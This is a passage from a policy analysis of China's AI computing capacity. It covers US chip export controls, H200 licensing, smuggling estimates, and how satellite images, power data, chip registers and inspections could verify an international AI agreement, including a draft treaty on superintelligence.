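Outside evidence may be more useful for showing "knowledge." The rule requires exporters and data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. A detailed public report linking a Malaysian tenant to a Chinese parent would make it harder for a supplier to claim it couldn't have known. Listed operators' accounts may also show that much of their revenue comes from one Chinese customer.

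The rule could also produce new evidence about Chinese demand. Mustaffa reports that investors and lenders are reassessing the risks in Johor. If many projects there stall while similar ones for American customers continue, Chinese companies were probably important to the stalled ones. Financing problems or a shortage of electricity could cause the same pattern, so observers would have to check individual projects.

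### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Outsiders have published far less about AI computing in Russia, Iran and North Korea than in China, too little to support similar national estimates. One firm figure for Russia comes from the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. In November 2021 the technology company Yandex entered Chervonenkis, then the country's fastest machine, with a score of 21.5 petaflops on the 64-bit benchmark. It has about 1,600 Nvidia A100s, equivalent to roughly 500 H100s, which is below the threshold in the November rule. The entry predates the sanctions of 2022, so it doesn't show what Russian companies have obtained since.

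It is hard to tell whether a country with no recorded data-center projects actually has none. Richardson and colleagues found projects in 123 of the 193 countries they searched, but some of the other 70 may not report theirs. Satellites can photograph North Korea as easily as Inner Mongolia, but analysts usually need an announcement or a news report to tell them where to look. They could also miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, which needs only one or two megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary office building.

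These countries could also rent computing elsewhere. The November rule covers their companies too, because all three are in Country Group D:5. Under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. US officials may therefore learn of some remote users whom outside observers could not identify.

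## Use in export controls and international agreements

Public estimates of China's AI capacity are good enough to show that Chinese companies get far fewer chips than they want. They rarely show whether a particular data center holds restricted chips, and they are too imprecise to confirm a detailed declaration of chip numbers. An agreement that limited small clusters of chips would have to rely on inspections and sales records. Satellite images would mainly help find the largest sites.

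### What each export-control question requires

| Question | Most useful evidence | Error it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Do the controls hold down China's total capacity? | Chip production, imports and official totals | Roughly a factor of two |
| Has a particular site received restricted chips? | Shipping records, serial numbers, witnesses | Large errors in the site's size, almost none about where its chips came from |
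| Would selling more H200s alter the balance? | License and delivery records, set against China's total | Roughly a factor of two |

Judging whether the controls hold down China's total capacity requires an estimate of what it would have been without them. McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. The same share of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 would be 4.6 to 5.8 million. Huawei's output for the year is about 880,000 H100e, and smuggling at the 2025 rate would add 480,000. With the smaller Chinese manufacturers included, China's total would be about 1.5 million, a third of the 4.6 million. Even if smuggling were three times as high, the total would be only about half of the 4.6 million.

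The weakest part of this calculation is the 20 percent share. American companies have increased their spending so fast that China's share of Nvidia's sales might have fallen anyway. At 10 percent, China would have bought 2.3 million H100e, and an error in the smuggling estimate could then close the gap. Better satellite images would not help, because the uncertainty is about what Chinese companies would have bought.

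License applications are more direct evidence of demand. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), companies applied to ship 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. If these were all H200s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed, they would exceed China's official total for September 2026 by about 30 percent. Sellers may have applied for more than their customers would have bought, but demand clearly far exceeded the legal supply.

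Estimates can be much less accurate and still support a direct comparison with American production. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of its ranges. Epoch AI separately reports that shipments of the TPU, an AI chip that Broadcom helps Google make, reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about three-quarters of the official total for all of China.

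### Restricted chips at a particular site

Enforcement officials need to know what kind of chips a site has and how they got there. They could not learn this from a more exact figure for the site's power. Huawei's campus at Horinger would look the same from above whether it held 81,000 H100e of Ascend chips or 200,000 H100e of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware describes project documents from Xinjiang that name the chips, but these show only what developers intended to install.

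Satellite images could help identify Nvidia's newest chips if officials also published the site's computing capacity, which could be compared with the power estimated from the images. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 480 to 560 H100-equivalents (H100e) per megawatt for Huawei's 910C and about 1,175 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, a 910C site might appear to have as many as 780 H100e per megawatt and a Blackwell site as few as 840, so the two would still be barely distinguishable. But H100s and H200s need more power than Blackwells for the same computing and would probably fall in the 910C's range. Officials would also have to report the capacity honestly and in a known number format. A suspicious result would be a good reason to investigate a site, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

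Legal H200 sales make export violations harder to identify. Before December 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data center had almost certainly arrived in violation of US rules. Now an investigator would have to compare the chip's serial number with export records to find out whether the shipment had a license. Blackwell chips remain much stronger evidence of a violation because the United States has not approved them for China.

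National smuggling estimates do not help show whether a particular data center has smuggled chips. Epoch AI draws its evidence of diverted chips mainly from public indictments and journalism, so a prosecutor who cited its estimate would largely be repeating evidence from earlier cases and news reports.

### Selling more H200s

The case-by-case license reviews that began in January cover the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Reuters reported in November, citing House Foreign Affairs Committee data, that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips by the end of May. They included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

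If all 879,000 chips were H200s, they would match Huawei's entire output for 2026 and add a third to China's official capacity. They would still add a sixth if the true capacity were twice the official figure, so showing that deliveries on this scale would matter does not require a precise estimate of China's total.

McGuire considered a larger sale, of three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026. He found that it would give China more computing power than the country could otherwise produce in any one year until at least 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000. When McGuire wrote, a data center with that many chips would have been about three times as powerful as the largest in the world. But it would have only about two-thirds the capacity that SpaceX's Colossus 2 had in August 2026, so the same sale would now do less to close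 the gap.

But few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. The records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

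Beijing also limits the imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under Chinese import licenses. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland. The committee's figure for Tencent is higher, perhaps because it includes AMD chips. Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by mid-November, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026).

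An analyst who added the approved chips to China's total would therefore overstate it by as much as a third. Any H200s that Chinese companies keep abroad count as computing they use in other countries. The low deliveries also complicate the claim that US controls hold China back, because by 2026 Chinese import policy was also restricting the supply of chips. McGuire considers Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 a negotiating tactic, but the motive does not affect the chip count.

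### The dispute over the capacity gap

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in detail that export controls work. America's best AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the companies' own plans would widen that gap to 17 times in 2027. Huawei aims to make up for weaker chips with larger numbers of them, but McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output.

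His conclusion holds despite a large error in one of its inputs. His main scenario put Huawei's 2025 output at 400,000 chips, half of what Epoch AI now estimates. But he also tried 800,000, and Huawei still produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

The controls plausibly caused much of this gap. They deny China the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC from making chips denser than a 5-nanometer equivalent until at least 2030. They also restrict high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei. That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from almost 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two ratios implies that Huawei, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory,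 would produce about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has drawn the opposite conclusion. "China is right behind us," he said in 2025, as quoted in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Huang is not neutral, but his argument has a plausible mechanism. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, Huawei gains customers, income and programmers who improve the software for its chips. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls and, by Huang's count, half by May 2025. James thinks the H200 has come too late to win the market back from Chinese manufacturers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to be used to train new ones.

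The Trump administration shares part of this view. McGuire says it decided to allow H200 sales partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a real competitor, which would make the controls less effective.

Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that comparing individual chips understates what China can do. He wants analysts to compare whole systems, because Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them with fast optical links. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is arguably most competitive in linking chips, since one of its systems links 384, while Nvidia's standard cabinet links 72. Huawei's 950DT may also match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for running chatbots. But better links do not increase the supply of chips, and McGuire calculates that even with high production, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 of the 384-chip systems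 by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable cabinets.

The controls could be limiting China's capacity now while also speeding up its chip industry. Huawei's output is expected to rise from about 550,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026. Even if the controls caused the entire increase, the extra 330,000 would make up for less than two-fifths of the chips that Washington approved in six months. About two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. So far, the controls have almost certainly reduced China's computing capacity more than they have increased it.

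The long-term claim is harder to test. Growth in Huawei's sales could come from a market created by the controls or from subsidies that Beijing would have paid anyway. Blablová and Rahman note that a government plan identified hardware as a weakness in 2017, five years before the controls on AI chips. Estimates of current capacity can't separate these causes. If Chinese memory production grows much faster than Epoch AI expects over the next few years, the argument that the controls speed up domestic supply will look stronger.

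### Estimating capacity and verifying a declaration

An estimate of a rival's capacity is useful if the true figure falls within a reasonable range, but verification requires establishing that the rival's own declaration is accurate and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, divides this task in two. Inspectors would first check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, then check that nobody is using chips without declaring it, in known or unknown data centers.

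Satellite estimates are too imprecise to verify chip numbers closely. Local authorities in the Horinger New Area put its AI capacity at 143,000 petaflops, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. That equals about 145,000 H100e. Huawei's campus there has an estimated 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which could be anywhere from a quarter of the official figure to nearly all of it. The Huawei estimate therefore couldn't show whether the authorities had exaggerated by a third.

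Claims about visible construction are easier to check. FAS could contradict the developer in Ajman, in the UAE, because satellite images show whether a steel frame has been built. If a treaty required countries to declare new data centers before building them, satellite images could be used to check compliance in the same way.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely.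 The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. To enforce this, countries would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100e in a declared and monitored facility. The limit follows from the time that 16 H100s would need to reach the training cap, at half their peak 8-bit speed:

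16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

The plan centers on chip inventories. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would compare the register with manufacturers' sales records and monitor new chips from the factory until installation.

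Declared facilities would also be subject to continuous verification, which could include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements. A country could request a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. Each country would be subject to at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The coalition's council would have to approve each one by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

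Scher and colleagues rate how useful each kind of evidence would be for international verification at different cluster sizes.

| Cluster size, H100e | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the training cap | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | 2 years |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
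| Sales and supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not test results, and public observers' experience with China suggests that some are optimistic. Under the plan, authorities would start monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day. Epoch AI's public database covers only a handful of the 52 Chinese facilities with more than 10,000 chips. Intelligence agencies can probably find more, and the Chinese government would have to declare the rest, but American officials would need a way to confirm the list.

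Electricity data would also have to improve. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could share it easily because it is less sensitive than other intelligence. Outsiders now get only regional or industry totals, which are too coarse to reveal a cluster of 10,000 H100e. Such a cluster would need about 21 MW of IT power on Huawei's hardware. With readings from individual substations, inspectors could look for large loads that did not match a declared factory or data center.

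Sales records also have gaps. Public researchers can locate only about a fifth of the Ascend chips Huawei has sold, so inspectors would need Huawei's own records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Nvidia's records of those chips would end with the buyer who diverted them.

The Chinese government could probably compile much of a register quickly, because its monitoring platforms already cover more than half of the country's official AI capacity. Convincing the US government that the register was complete would be harder.

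### Horinger under the draft's limits

For some purposes, the width of a satellite estimate matters little. The estimate for Huawei's campus ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, but even the low end is 2,250 times the draft's cluster limit, and the high end is about 8,800 times. Running at half its peak speed, the campus would reach the training cap in about eight hours at the low end and two hours at the high end.

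Satellite images would therefore be enough to show that the site belonged on the register if it held any AI chips. They could also expose a gross misstatement. If China declared 10,000 H100e at Horinger, the figure would be far below the estimated range, which would justify requesting an inspection. If it declared the campus shut down, vapor over the cooling towers or spinning fans would contradict the claim.

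Images alone could not confirm the inventory. If China declared 81,000 H100e and the campus really had 100,000, both numbers would fit the images. The undeclared 19,000 would be almost 1,200 times the cluster limit and could reach the training cap in about 15 hours. Even if better analysis of cooling equipment narrowed the satellite estimate to within 10 percent, an uncertainty of about 8,000 H100e would remain, so inspectors would have to count the chips.

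Monitors would also have to know what the chips were doing. The draft agreement permits data centers to keep running existing models, which can produce the same rooftop heat as training a new one. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of connections between chips, because current training methods need much faster connections than running a finished model does. An inspector inside the building could check the connection speed.

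Epoch AI also had to assume the chip type at VNET's campus in Ulanqab. A register would require the actual chip model and quantity, so an accurate one would replace most of the assumptions behind the public estimates.

### Other verification studies

Baker and colleagues are more skeptical about satellites. Their paper, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, describes six main ways to verify an agreement: security features built into chips, devices that monitor the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. It lists satellite images and open-source information only as "less robust" supplements.

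Under proposed international agreements, inspectors would put trusted electricity meters inside known data centers rather than search the grid for unknown ones. They could then check whether the work an operator declared would account for the power its chips had used. This could reveal an undeclared training run even if the operator's chip inventory was accurate.

Most of this technology isn't ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that operators could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The paper covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, so it doesn't support the draft treaty's much stricter limit of 16 H100e.

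A second study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), considers satellite monitoring feasible within a year for detecting the construction of data centers, chip factories and power infrastructure, but unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. Epoch AI partly overcame this limitation at Horinger by using the density of cooling equipment to separate probable AI buildings from the others on the campus. However, a treaty dispute might require proof, which this method doesn't provide. The study also suggests using infrared images, since a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

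Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher on the Baker paper, and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or their power use. FAS replied that images still provide an independent check on construction and a broad estimate of capacity. Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about power, which Epoch AI can usually estimate to within a factor of 1.4. They were right that images reveal little about the type of chip, and therefore largely right about the number.

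### National technical means

In arms-control treaties, "national technical means" of verification are a state's own satellites and other sensors. Soviet objections to inspections on Soviet territory blocked arms-control agreements for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence gathering, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

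The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 committed the United States and the Soviet Union to verify compliance by national technical means, such as satellites, and not to interfere with each other's. Scher and colleagues copied the non-interference rule into their draft agreement, along with a ban on deliberate concealment. Satellites are useful for verification only if the other side does not interfere with them.

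Early arms-control treaties worked partly because they limited things that satellites could count. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles, and missile silos are large and fixed. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Later treaties covered more, so inspectors needed more access. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could weigh large vehicles leaving a missile factory and x-ray some of them. START I, signed in 1991, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

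A data-center campus, like a missile silo, can be seen from outside, but its chips are indoors and movable. An AI agreement that relied on national technical means alone would have to limit something visible, such as the power of each campus. If the limit were 500 MW of IT power and analysts estimated a site at 700 MW, there would be roughly a 10 percent chance that the site complied. A power limit would be much easier to check than a limit of 16 H100e, but also much weaker, because it would allow any number of campuses just under the limit. China might also object, since Nvidia's newest hardware provides more than twice as much computing per megawatt as Huawei's.

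The precedent also depends on each side trusting its own evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties struggle to check the findings of national intelligence agencies. In a treaty between the United States and China, each government could act on its own secret images but might have trouble persuading other members that a violation had occurred.

### What officials have disclosed

Official statements show that the US government has good records of legal chip exports. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Kessler described the H200 shipments to Congress in July and mentioned a confidential list that the Commerce Department had provided. The House committee's figures on applications and approvals also came from data that the government doesn't normally publish.

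Much less is public about what officials know of smuggled chips and Chinese chip production. The official who accused DeepSeek of training on Blackwell chips would not explain how the government knew. The Commerce Department's forecast of 200,000 Chinese AI chips for 2025 now looks far too low, unless the department used a narrow definition or was deliberately cautious. Either way, the public record gives no reason to assume that secret estimates of production are much better than the open ones.

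ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses American computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. Members of Congress seem to want better information too. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance a bill on licenses for certain chip exports and 47–0 to advance another that would commission a report on China's AI capabilities (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).
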